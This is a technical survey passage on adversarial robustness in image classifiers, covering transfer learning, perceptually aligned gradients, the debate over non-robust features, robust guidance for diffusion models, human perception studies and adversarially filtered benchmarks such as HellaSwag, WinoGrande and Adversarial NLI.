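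A robust model could also transfer better than an ordinary one despite lower ImageNet accuracy. A DenseNet-161 trained for robustness with ε = 3 scored 66.1% on ImageNet, against 77.4% for the ordinary version, but 98.7% after transfer to CIFAR-10, against 97.8%. On Pets, however, the robust model scored 91.9% and the ordinary one 94.6%, so a strongly robust network is a better starting point only for some tasks.

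The best perturbation size, ε, varied by dataset. For ResNet-50 with fixed features, it was 3 on CIFAR-10 and 0.03 on Pets. Raising ε from 0 to 3 increased accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.6% to 94.8% but reduced it on Pets from 90.9% to 82.5%.

A likely reason is how fine the relevant details are. Suppose two classes differ in a single pixel, by less than ε. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that small, so it cannot separate the classes. This could happen with similar dog breeds. CIFAR images are 32 pixels wide, and researchers enlarge them to 224 for an ImageNet network. Each original pixel then covers about 49 pixels, which makes the difference between two images about seven times as large under the ℓ2 norm. Details that matter in CIFAR are therefore more likely to exceed ε.

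To test this, Salman and colleagues shrank the pictures in all 12 data sets to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged them again. The other data sets then behaved much like CIFAR. These are the fixed-feature results for ResNet-50 on four of them:

| Target, at 32 × 32 pixels | Ordinary | Best robust | Best ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 56.6% | 78.9% | 3 |
| Pets | 54.0% | 70.2% | 1 |
| Flowers | 66.7% | 78.3% | 3 |
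| Aircraft | 15.9% | 28.6% | 3 |

The same network had gained less than half a point on full-resolution Pets, which suggests that the CIFAR gains come partly from robustness to low resolution. An ordinary network's features work badly on blurred, enlarged pictures, and a robust network's features work better. That is useful, but it is not evidence of better features for every task. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference here too, reducing the gain on low-resolution Pets from 16.2 points to 1.4.

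### Small target data sets

Robust pretraining helps most when labels are scarce. Utrera, Kravitz and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with three robust ones in *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020). They used six target data sets and trained on between 100 examples and the full training set. They repeated most runs with different random samples, fine-tuning 14,400 networks. The table shows accuracy for the ordinary network and the best robust one, which had ε = 3 under the ℓ2 norm. They retrained only the last nine convolutional layers and the classifier.

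| Target data set | Network | 100 examples | 1,600 examples | All examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 48.5% | 79.7% | 95.4% |
| | Robust | 51.9% | 83.8% | 95.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | Ordinary | 23.5% | 62.1% | 95.3% |
| | Robust | 37.9% | 77.8% | 96.0% |
| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | Ordinary | 34.3% | 74.1% | 98.1% |
| | Robust | 51.8% | 85.0% | 98.4% |

On SVHN, the robust network did about as well with 400 examples (62.0%) as the ordinary one with 1,600. With the full data sets, the gap shrank to less than a percentage point on all six tasks, and pretraining no longer helped on some of them. For example, a network trained from scratch on SVHN reached 96.5%, better than either pretrained network, though unlike them it could adjust all its layers.

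Robust networks also learned faster. With 3,200 training examples, they were ahead on all six tasks after 11 passes through the data and still ahead after 21. Fine-tuning takes the same amount of compute for both kinds of network, but Utrera and colleagues used robust networks trained with a 20-step attack, which requires about 21 times as much compute as standard pretraining.

Most of that computation seems unnecessary. A network trained against a one-step attack transferred almost as well. Random noise of the same size also improved transfer over ordinary training, but much less than an attack did. The adversary therefore matters more here than in language model fine-tuning, where random noise produced most of the gain.

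All six target data sets consist of pictures 28 or 32 pixels wide, which Utrera and colleagues enlarged. The resolution experiment by Salman and colleagues suggests that robust networks should do best on such pictures, so their advantage is probably smaller on small data sets of sharp photographs. Utrera and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment in which an ImageNet network trained against ℓ∞ attacks transferred to CIFAR worse than an ordinary one. They attribute the difference to the choice of attack.

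### A theory of robust transfer

Researchers disagree about why a less accurate network should have more reusable features. One idea is that robust networks rely on features closer to those people use. In *Adversarial Training Helps Transfer Learning via Better Representations*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021) offer a different explanation, based on a simple linear model.

In their model, a network learns from many source tasks before moving to a target task. In task *t*, an input with label *y* (+1 or −1) is *y* times a signal vector $\mu_t$, plus noise. The signals of all the tasks lie in the same small subspace, and learning that subspace helps with the target task. The learner first fits a direction β to each source task and then combines the directions to estimate the subspace.

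Let $\hat\mu_t$ be the signal estimated from the training data. With an ℓ2 attack of size ε, the learner chooses β, with length at most 1, to minimize

$$-\,\beta\cdot\hat\mu_t + \varepsilon\,\|\beta\|_2$$

If $\hat\mu_t$ is shorter than ε, the best choice is β = 0, and the task no longer affects the estimate of the shared subspace. If it is longer, β points along $\hat\mu_t$, as in ordinary training. Suppose some tasks have signals of length 1, others have signals of length 10, and noise shifts every estimate by about 0.5. The estimated directions are much less reliable for the weak signals, but ordinary training gives both groups equal weight. Training against an attack with ε = 3 removes the weak signals. Accuracy on those tasks collapses, but the estimate of the shared subspace improves.

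Under the ℓ∞ norm, the penalty becomes ε‖β‖₁, which removes individual inputs with little signal. This helps when only a few inputs matter. Deng and colleagues prove that without either kind of structure, adversarial training cannot improve much on ordinary training, which is already close to the best possible.

The model shows how a network can get worse at its original tasks and better at new ones. But it does not show that an adversary is necessary for this, because the attack is equivalent to an ordinary penalty on β. The model also has only linear layers, so it cannot predict how large the effect should be in a ResNet.

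Deng and colleagues also pretrained a ResNet-18 using labels for only a tenth of ImageNet. Adversarial pretraining raised its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.0% to 82.8%. When they added the other nine tenths, labeled with the network's own predictions, adversarial pretraining raised accuracy from 78.8% to 87.8%. The gain was about as large with ten times as many images, although CIFAR-10 is again a low-resolution target.

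### Object detection and corrupted pictures

Salman and colleagues also used robust ResNet-50s as starting points for object detection and instance segmentation (outlining each object). The best robust network beat the ordinary one on both the PASCAL VOC and COCO data sets. However, they compared one ordinary network with the best of several robust ones, and they used standard software with settings tuned for a slightly different ResNet-50. That version, without adversarial training, scored 0.07 points higher than their best robust network on COCO detection.

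Yamada and Otani (2022) later got less favourable results with the same published networks. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, they fine-tuned four of them, with ε from 0.1 to 5, for detection on COCO and for labelling every pixel in pictures of scenes. Networks with larger ε did worse on clean pictures. This fits the idea that only a small ε suits detailed photographs, and it makes a large gain unlikely.

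Yamada and Otani mainly tested whether robustness itself carries over to a new task, and found that it does so only partly. With its features frozen, a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix stayed more robust than an ordinary one, losing 16% of its detection score on noisy COCO images while the ordinary network lost 36%. It kept some advantage in detection after full fine-tuning, but a Swin Transformer of similar size with no robustness training did better. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary ResNet-50 was the most robust after fine-tuning. A robust network chosen to improve accuracy on a new task may therefore not be robust once it has been adapted.

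### Comparison with image-text pretraining

These experiments mostly compared robust ResNets with ordinary ResNets, both trained on ImageNet alone. Developers now have much stronger starting points, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. CLIP has one network that turns pictures into vectors and another that does the same for text, and training moves the vectors of matching pairs closer together. CLIP can then classify a picture by comparing it with a short description of each class, without labelled examples of the new task, which is called zero-shot classification.

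*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports zero-shot results for ordinary CLIP on several of the data sets that Salman and colleagues used. CLIP scored 95.6% on CIFAR-10 and 77.9% on Cars. The best robust ResNet features scored 95.5% and 51.4%, using a classifier trained on thousands of labelled pictures from each set. CLIP did worse on CIFAR-100 (75.8% against 81.2%) and on Aircraft (31.6% against 44.2%). The comparison is loose, because CLIP is a larger model and was trained on hundreds of times as much data. But on Cars, changing the model and data made a much larger difference (26.5 points) than adding robustness to a ResNet (6.8 points).

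### Adversarially pretrained vision-language models

Adversarial training might still improve models like CLIP. Early attempts fine-tuned the finished model on adversarial ImageNet pictures, which made it more robust but damaged its ability to recognise other things. Wang and colleagues instead used adversarial training from the start of pretraining. For a picture with vector $u_i$ and matching caption vector $v_i$, the image half of CLIP's loss is

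$$-\log\frac{\exp(\cos(u_i,v_i)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(u_i,v_k)/\tau)}$$

where the sum covers all captions in the batch and τ is a learned constant. The attack alters the picture to raise this loss, so that it seems to match the wrong captions. To save computation, Wang and colleagues showed the model most of its 5.8 billion samples at a resolution of 112 by 112 pixels with a two-step attack, and used larger pictures and more steps only near the end.

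The table compares their model, ΔCLIP, with two ordinary models and two earlier methods, TeCoA and FARE, which fine-tune CLIP adversarially. All scores are zero-shot. The third column averages nine data sets, including Cars, Pets and CIFAR-100. The attack in the last column has ε = 4/255.

| Model | ImageNet | Nine other data sets | ImageNet-A | ImageNet under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 76.6% | 72.7% | 77.5% | 0% |
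| OpenCLIP | 72.8% | 73.4% | 46.5% | not reported |
| CLIP with TeCoA | 74.9% | 47.8% | 19.8% | 42.5% |
| CLIP with FARE | 70.8% | 56.6% | 23.7% | 35.4% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% | 73.0% | 46.1% | 60.0% |

ΔCLIP is far more robust than the fine-tuned models and roughly as accurate as the ordinary ones on clean pictures. But it is larger than the other models, and it trained on different pictures, partly with improved captions written by an AI. Without an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, there is no way to tell whether adversarial training raised or lowered its clean accuracy. Much of its most impressive gain, from 79.4% to 91.7% on Cars, probably comes from the data, because OpenCLIP, an ordinary model trained on other web pictures, scores 89.6%. On satellite photographs, ΔCLIP scored only 37.8%, compared with about 62% for both ordinary models.

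Wang and colleagues then used ΔCLIP as the visual part of LLaVA, a system that answers questions about pictures by connecting an image model to a language model. Against a LLaVA with ordinary CLIP at a lower resolution, the robust version was better on three of four tasks, including questions about text in pictures (42.7% against 37.0%). Against ordinary CLIP at the same resolution, it was slightly worse on all seven benchmarks:

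| Benchmark | LLaVA with ordinary CLIP | LLaVA with ΔCLIP | ΔCLIP and adversarial tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 76.6 | 75.9 | 69.4 |
| GQA (reasoning about scenes) | 62.0 | 61.8 | 57.1 |
| TextVQA (text in pictures) | 46.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 |
| ScienceQA | 69.6 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| VizWiz (questions from blind people) | 54.1 | 52.2 | 53.8 |
| MME (perception) | 1,511 | 1,442 | 1,326 |
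| POPE (avoiding imagined objects) | 85.9 | 84.8 | 83.0 |

The last column shows results with a second round of adversarial training, at ε = 8/255, while LLaVA learns to follow instructions. This made the system more robust to strong attacks but further lowered most of its ordinary scores. According to the paper's abstract, the system reasons better and hallucinates less than "baselines", but on these benchmarks that is true only compared with earlier robust models. Adversarial pretraining greatly reduced the loss in ordinary performance that came with robustness here, but it did not make the system better at ordinary tasks.

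Two 2026 papers try to recover the clean accuracy that CLIP loses in adversarial fine-tuning. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* reports that earlier robust versions of CLIP scored 49–56% on clean zero-shot tasks, while its own method, which concentrates on the early layers, keeps accuracy at 64–67%. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* preserves more of CLIP's clean accuracy by making adversarial fine-tuning resemble the original pretraining, using web images and captions instead of ImageNet labels.

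## Perception experiments: features that look right to people

Robust networks may transfer well because they rely on features closer to the ones people use. The first evidence came from gradients. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, displayed as a picture, shows which pixels affect a network's answer most. Tsipras and colleagues found that an ordinary network's gradient looks like noise, while the gradient of an adversarially trained network traces the edges of the object. They only rescaled and clipped the gradients for display, whereas earlier researchers had needed elaborate processing to get anything recognisable from ordinary networks.

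Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with a much larger perturbation size than in training. For photographs, they used 40 instead of 1 under the ℓ2 norm. The ordinary network's adversarial examples looked like noisy versions of the original images, but many of the robust network's looked like real examples of another class. Researchers now say that robust networks have perceptually aligned gradients.

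The proposed explanation is that people ignore tiny pixel changes, and adversarial training makes a network insensitive to them too. The network then has to base its answers on larger patterns, which people can also see. Tsipras and colleagues judged the pictures by eye and called these experiments exploratory.

### The robust-features account

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary photographs contain patterns that predict the label but that people cannot see. In their definition, a feature *f* is any function that turns a picture into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

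$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

For a linear feature **w**·**x**, an ℓ2 attack of size ε lowers the correlation by ε times the length of **w**. Suppose two features each have a correlation of 0.5 and ε is 0.1. If **w** has length 2, the correlation under attack is 0.3, so the feature is robust. If **w** has length 10, the correlation becomes −0.5 and the feature points to the wrong class. Ordinary training uses both features because both lower the loss, but adversarial training penalizes reliance on the fragile one.

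Ilyas and colleagues also used a simple model to explain why gradients become easier to read. The model has two classes, which are bell-shaped clouds of points centred on μ and −μ. The best linear classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance, and its gradient points in the direction of these weights. Suppose the first input has mean 1 and variance 1, and the second has mean 0.2 and variance 0.01. The weights are then 1 and 20, so the gradient points almost entirely along the second input, although the classes differ five times as much in the first.

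Adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if each variance *v* were larger:

$$v_{\mathrm{robust}} = \frac{v}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\lambda}+\frac{v^2}{4}}$$

Here λ gets smaller as the attack gets stronger. With λ = 10, the two variances become 1.19 and 0.137, and the weights become 0.84 and 1.46. The gradient now aligns much more closely with the difference between the classes because the classifier gives less weight to some of its most reliable evidence. In this model, better-looking gradients therefore come with lower accuracy.

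### Training on robust features alone

To test the account on real pictures, Ilyas and colleagues built a version of CIFAR-10 that contains mainly robust features:

1. Train a robust network on CIFAR-10.
2. Take a training picture, such as a frog, and another training picture chosen at random.
3. Alter the random picture, over 1,000 gradient steps, until the robust network computes nearly the same features from it as from the frog.
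4. Label the altered picture "frog" and add it to the new training set.
5. After repeating this for every picture, train a new network on the new set in the ordinary way.

The random picture has no connection with the label, so patterns that the robust network ignores should be useless in the new set. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built another set in the same way with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. They tested every network on the original test pictures:

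| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, ε = 0.25 | Under attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original pictures | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original pictures | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, robust-features set | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, control set | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The network trained on the robust-features set became fairly robust even though its training included no attacks, so vulnerability depends partly on the data and not only on the training method. But its clean accuracy was almost 10 points lower than that of a network trained on the original pictures.

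### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues also built training sets in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Give each picture a new class, either at random or by always taking the next class in the list, so that every cat becomes a deer and every dog a frog.
3. Use PGD to alter the picture slightly, so that the network assigns it to the new class.
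4. Label the altered picture with the new class.
5. Train a new network on these pictures and test it on the original, correctly labelled test set.

On CIFAR-10 the perturbation size was 0.5 under the ℓ2 norm. Spread evenly, this changes each pixel value by about 2 on the 0–255 scale, so an altered cat still looks like a cat. Ilyas and colleagues repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups many of ImageNet's animal classes into nine broad ones:

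| Training labels | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random new class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The result for the next-class labels is more surprising, because the visible shapes in that training set are consistently paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from those shapes would label the test set's cats as deer. The new network made this kind of error only 16.2% of the time. When Ilyas and colleagues computed the alterations with a robust network instead, the new network gave the correct class for 5.8% of test pictures and the next class for 65.5%.

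Ordinary networks can therefore reach useful accuracy using patterns that people do not notice. This fits the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that Tsipras and colleagues found in their artificial task. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) points out that people do have some sense of what misleads machines. When asked which labels a computer would give to adversarial images, subjects guessed well above chance for most of the images.

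### What the critics replied

The online journal *Distill* invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarizes six comments and reports no failed replications. Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were sceptical at first, but both reproduced the experiments that used wrong labels. The disagreement was mostly about what the results meant.

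*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested whether the alterations had also made each picture very slightly more like its new class in ways a robust classifier could use. Goh trained a linear classifier using only robust features. It scored 23.5% after training on the random labels but 6.8%, worse than guessing, after training on the next-class labels. Robust features therefore probably account for part of the 63.3% accuracy from random labels, but they do not seem to account for the 43.7% from next-class labels.

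*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs adversarial examples that contain no useful features. The attack pushes one network towards the wrong class while keeping the predictions of ten others correct. These examples fooled the target network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas ordinary PGD examples fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. Training on them with next-class labels gave 2.5% accuracy on the original test set, compared with 23.7% for PGD examples. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit quirks of a single network.

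*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) used unaltered pictures. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% accuracy, used it to label the CIFAR-10 training set, and kept only the 18,768 pictures it labelled wrongly. A new network trained on those pictures and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the real test set. Wallace attributes this to distillation, in which the wrong labels pass on what the first network learned. In a more extreme case, a network that recognised handwritten digits labelled pictures of clothes, and a new network trained on those pictures and labels recognised 91% of real digits.

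Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They accepted that features pass from one network to another, but argued that this can produce accuracy on real pictures only if the features are useful there. They also pointed out that Nakkiran's examples fool the original network just as reliably, yet a new network cannot learn the true classes from them. Distillation from consistent labels is therefore not a sufficient explanation. This is a good reply, and it leaves a narrower claim than the original paper's title suggests. Useful but fragile features exist, and they cause some adversarial examples. Researchers are still proposing other causes, as in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025). (Superposition means that a network represents more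 features than it has neurons.)

### Recovering and editing pictures

If a robust network's features match what people see, researchers should be able to recover a recognisable picture from them. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) tested this by altering one picture until its features in the network's second-to-last layer matched those of a target picture. With an ordinary network, the altered picture had nearly the same features as the target but still looked like the starting picture. With a robust network, it came to look like the target. This also worked for objects from classes outside the training set.

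Engstrom and colleagues also altered pictures to increase the value of a single feature in the robust network, and recognisable stripes or red limbs appeared. Ordinary networks usually gave meaningless patterns unless researchers added constraints that favour natural-looking pictures, which make it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network. This evidence is mainly example pictures, without ratings from independent viewers.

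Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the same property to generate pictures. They sampled a blurry starting image from a simple statistical model of the class, then ran PGD to raise the classifier's score for that class. To repair a damaged picture, they raised the score for its class while penalizing changes outside the damaged area. The same classifier could also turn sketches into photograph-like images and sharpen small pictures. The sharpened pictures scored only slightly better than simple interpolation on the standard measure of pixel accuracy, at 21.53 decibels versus 21.30.

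On ImageNet, the robust classifier's generated pictures scored better than those of BigGAN, the leading generator of the time, on one quality measure and far worse on another. The robust classifier had an Inception Score of 259.0, compared with BigGAN's 233.1. This score rises when another classifier labels the generated pictures confidently and the labels are varied. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. The robust classifier's FID was 36.0, compared with BigGAN's 7.4.

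The FID is more believable here. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are adversarial examples, which often make other classifiers highly confident, and this confidence raises the Inception Score. On CIFAR-10, the robust classifier was behind BigGAN even on the Inception Score (7.5 compared with 9.2). This was impressive for a network trained only to classify, but it was not a better image generator than BigGAN. The ImageNet classifier was also only 45% accurate at classification. *MAGIC* (2022) trained against smaller perturbations, which kept classification accuracy high and still allowed image synthesis.

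### Guiding diffusion models

A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. To get a picture of a chosen class, developers can add the gradient of a classifier at each step:

$$\text{guidance} = s\,\nabla_{x_t} \log p(y \mid x_t, t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the partly denoised picture at step *t*, *y* is the chosen class and *s* sets the strength. The method depends on the classifier's gradient, but ordinary training evaluates only the classifier's answers, so the gradient can change almost arbitrarily without affecting the training loss or accuracy.

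Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, therefore trained the guiding classifier adversarially. Since it has to classify pictures that are already noisy, they stopped each attack as soon as it fooled the classifier, so that training did not become impossibly hard. They tested the method on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels:

| Guidance | FID (lower is better) | Precision | Recall |
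|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Ordinary classifier | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Robust classifier | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

Precision measures how realistic the pictures are, and recall measures how much of the variety of real pictures they cover. Nearly all of the improvement in FID came from using a classifier at all, and robustness added only 0.12. The robust classifier made the pictures more realistic but less varied. Increasing *s* has the same effect, so some of the difference may be equivalent to stronger guidance.

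Human raters compared pictures generated from the same random noise and clearly preferred those made with the robust classifier. Their preference is useful evidence because FID relies on a neural network, which gradients from an ordinary classifier might partly fool.

The gain has had little effect on later image generators, which mostly don't use a separate classifier. They usually rely on classifier-free guidance instead, in which the diffusion model compares its own predictions with and without the user's prompt. These systems also work from free text, so scores on ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a poor way to compare them with Kawar and colleagues' system. Researchers still use robust guidance, however. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), for example, trains its guiding classifier against PGD.

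### Tests with human observers

In 2023, Jenelle Feather and colleagues used model metamers to test how closely networks match human perception. A model metamer is an artificial picture or sound that produces nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a natural one. The researchers made metamers by the same procedure used to recover a picture from its features, then asked people to identify them. If the network and the person ignore the same details, the person should recognise the metamer.

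According to the summary in *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025), participants could make out some metamers from the early layers of ordinary networks, but those from deep layers looked like noise and accuracy was close to chance. Results were similar for sounds, where participants chose from 793 words. Feather and colleagues tried several remedies, including training on pictures with altered textures and removing fine detail. Adversarial training helped most, but a gap remained.

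*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that metamers are easier to recognise when they match several networks at once. Much of the mismatch with human perception may therefore come from quirks of individual networks, which methods other than adversarial training can also reduce.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether a robust network can predict which changes will alter what people see. They used ResNet-50s to alter photographs of nine kinds of animal, shifting them either away from the correct class or towards a chosen one. Online participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then picked which of the nine animals it showed.

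When a robust network altered pictures with an ℓ2 perturbation size of 30, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the alterations targeted a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by chance. Alterations from an ordinary network had almost no effect. Blending in a real picture of the target animal, with the same limit on the size of the change, did not work either. The effect was similar for photographs from the internet and social media, at 55%, and varied little with viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds.

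These effects are large, but the changes are visible. A perturbation of size 30, spread evenly over the picture, changes each pixel value by about 20 on the 0–255 scale, ten times as much as the attacks used to train the best-performing network. The experiment shows that robust networks can edit pictures efficiently in ways that make sense to people. People were still harder to fool than a robust network, and misleading them equally often took a change about twice as large.

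The match between robust networks and people is useful for teaching people to tell visual categories apart. *L-WISE* (2024) reports that a robust network's score for the correct class strongly predicts how often people get a picture wrong. Altering a picture to raise the score made it easier for people to recognise. The method uses both findings to choose and enhance pictures for learners.

However, a network whose features look right to people near ordinary photographs may still differ from human perception on other inputs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) studies all the inputs that a network would assign to a class, most of which look nothing like photographs. It compares the main directions of variation among these inputs with those among natural pictures. The match improves with robustness, but even for the most robust networks it is only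 slightly better than for random directions.

### Capability or interpretation

Features that match human perception mainly make networks easier to interpret. They do not make networks more capable in general, because networks can classify better by using patterns that people do not see. The clearest gain in ordinary performance was in image generation, but it was small, and later generators used a different approach.

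Even as an aid to interpretation, it applies mostly to robust networks themselves. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses robust networks to find meaningful changes to a picture that would alter a classifier's answer. These changes are easier to understand than adversarial noise, but they may leave out patterns that an ordinary classifier depends on. Ilyas and colleagues argue that no explanation of a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as the network relies on patterns people cannot see. Adversarial training avoids this problem by producing a different network, which is usually less accurate.

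Readable gradients can also help attackers. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a trained network to reconstruct private data, such as the face of a person the network can identify. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that the gradients of adversarially trained face-recognition networks trace the eyes, nose and mouth throughout the attack, and linked this kind of alignment to greater vulnerability.

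## Experiments with adversarially collected and filtered data

Adversarial training makes harder examples by altering existing ones. Researchers can also look for natural examples that a model already gets wrong. In adversarial data collection, people write examples that fool a current model. In adversarial filtering, an algorithm keeps only the candidates that a model fails on. ImageNet-A, for example, is a set of photographs filtered this way.

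Both kinds of data can be used to test or train models. These data sets were much harder for the models of their time than for people. Training on them usually improves performance on tests built the same way, but results on ordinary tests are mixed.

### HellaSwag and machine-written answers

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced adversarial filtering to build a test of common sense. Each question gives a video caption and four possible continuations. One is the real next caption, and a language model wrote the other three. People answered 88% of the questions correctly and the best models at the time less than 60%, but BERT soon reached 86%.

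In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) found that BERT hardly needed to understand the questions, because it had mostly learned to recognise the style of the machine-written continuations. When they removed the first caption, its accuracy fell only from 86.7% to 74.8%. When they also shuffled the words within each continuation, its accuracy was still 60.4%, far above the 25% expected from guessing.

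They therefore built a harder test, HellaSwag, with better generated text and a stronger filter:

1. Take the opening of a video description or a how-to article, together with its real continuation.
2. Have GPT, an early OpenAI language model, write many wrong continuations.
3. Split the questions randomly into two parts, and train BERT-Large on one part to tell real continuations from generated ones.
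4. In the other part, replace the generated continuations that BERT-Large spots easily.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new splits until BERT-Large's accuracy stops falling.
6. Show the results to people, and replace any generated continuation that they find realistic.

The filter works only if the generator is good enough. With SWAG's older generator, BERT-Large's accuracy never fell below about 75%, but with GPT it dropped below 30%. Longer continuations contain more mistakes for people to notice, but they also make it easier for BERT to recognise generated text, so Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences for the how-to articles.

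On the finished test, people scored 95.6% and BERT-Large scored 47.3%. An older model scored only 33.3%, down from 59% on SWAG, even though the filter had used BERT alone. The filter had therefore exposed weaknesses that several models shared.

### AFLite and WinoGrande

HellaSwag's method needs many generated answers and retrains a large model in every round. AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering", only removes examples from an existing data set, and it uses simple linear classifiers. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced it for pronoun puzzles like those in the Winograd Schema Challenge. In one of the original puzzles, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too large, and the reader must work out what "it" refers to. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase.

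Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, later stated the goal formally. From a data set *D*, choose a subset *S* of at least *n* examples that is as unpredictable as possible:

$$\min_{S\subset D,\;|S|\ge n} R(\Phi,S)$$

Here Φ is a fixed way of turning examples into numbers. *R* is the average accuracy of simple classifiers that train on part of *S* and predict the labels of the rest. There are far too many subsets to try them all, so AFLite removes the most predictable examples a few at a time. For WinoGrande, it started with about 53,000 questions:

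1. Fine-tune RoBERTa on 6,000 questions, discard those, and use the model to convert each of the remaining 47,000 into a list of numbers.
2. Train 64 linear classifiers, each on a different random set of 10,000 questions, and have each one predict the answers to the rest.
3. Score every question by the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the 500 questions with the highest scores, as long as those scores are at least 0.75.
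5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until fewer than 500 questions qualify for removal.

In the first round, each question gets about 50 predictions. AFLite may remove a question if 45 are correct, a score of 0.9, but keeps it if 30 are correct, a score of 0.6. Many of the removed questions had a pattern that is hard to see in any one question, such as a positive word that pointed to the option described positively.

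The filter left 12,282 questions. On the test portion, people scored 94.0% and RoBERTa scored 79.1%, where guessing would give 50%. RoBERTa reached 79.1% only when it was also trained on the removed questions. With the 9,248 filtered training questions alone, it did no better than chance, whereas training on 10,234 questions from the unfiltered training set gave 74.7%. RoBERTa evidently had to be trained on easy questions to do well on the hard ones.

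A filtered test can also be hard for the wrong reasons. When Le Bras and colleagues applied AFLite to SNLI, the collection of sentence pairs used in the SMART experiments, RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%, but human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. They acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are simply easy. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) objects that many of WinoGrande's filtered sentences are not true Winograd puzzles, and notes that a later system reached 91.2% "despite little progress in commonsense reasoning". *WinoWhat* (2025) reports that GPT-4 scored 87.5% after seeing a few examples.

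### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid people to write natural language inference (NLI) examples that would fool a model. In NLI, a model reads a passage and a statement, and decides whether the passage implies the statement, contradicts it or does neither. Writers received a passage and one of these labels, and had to write a statement that fit the label but that the model would misclassify. They saw the model's prediction after each attempt and could try up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. At least two other people then checked the statements that had fooled the model.

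After each round, Nie and colleagues trained a stronger model on the new data and repeated the process. The first model was BERT, trained on ordinary NLI data. In the second and third rounds, the writers faced a group of RoBERTa models also trained on data from the earlier rounds. The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text to the Wikipedia passages.

| Round | Attempts that fooled the model, after checking | Average number of tries | RoBERTa's final test score | Checkers who agreed with the writer's label |
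|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.3% | 3.4 | 73.8% | 86.1% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 6.4 | 48.9% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 8.6% | 6.4 | 44.4% | 83.9% |

The fourth column shows results for a RoBERTa model trained on ordinary data and data from all three rounds. Guessing would give 33%. Nie and colleagues did not measure human accuracy, but the agreement rates, a rough guide to it, are close to those for ordinary NLI data sets (about 85%). The slight rise in the second column comes from the new kinds of text. On Wikipedia passages alone, the third-round figure was 6.9%.

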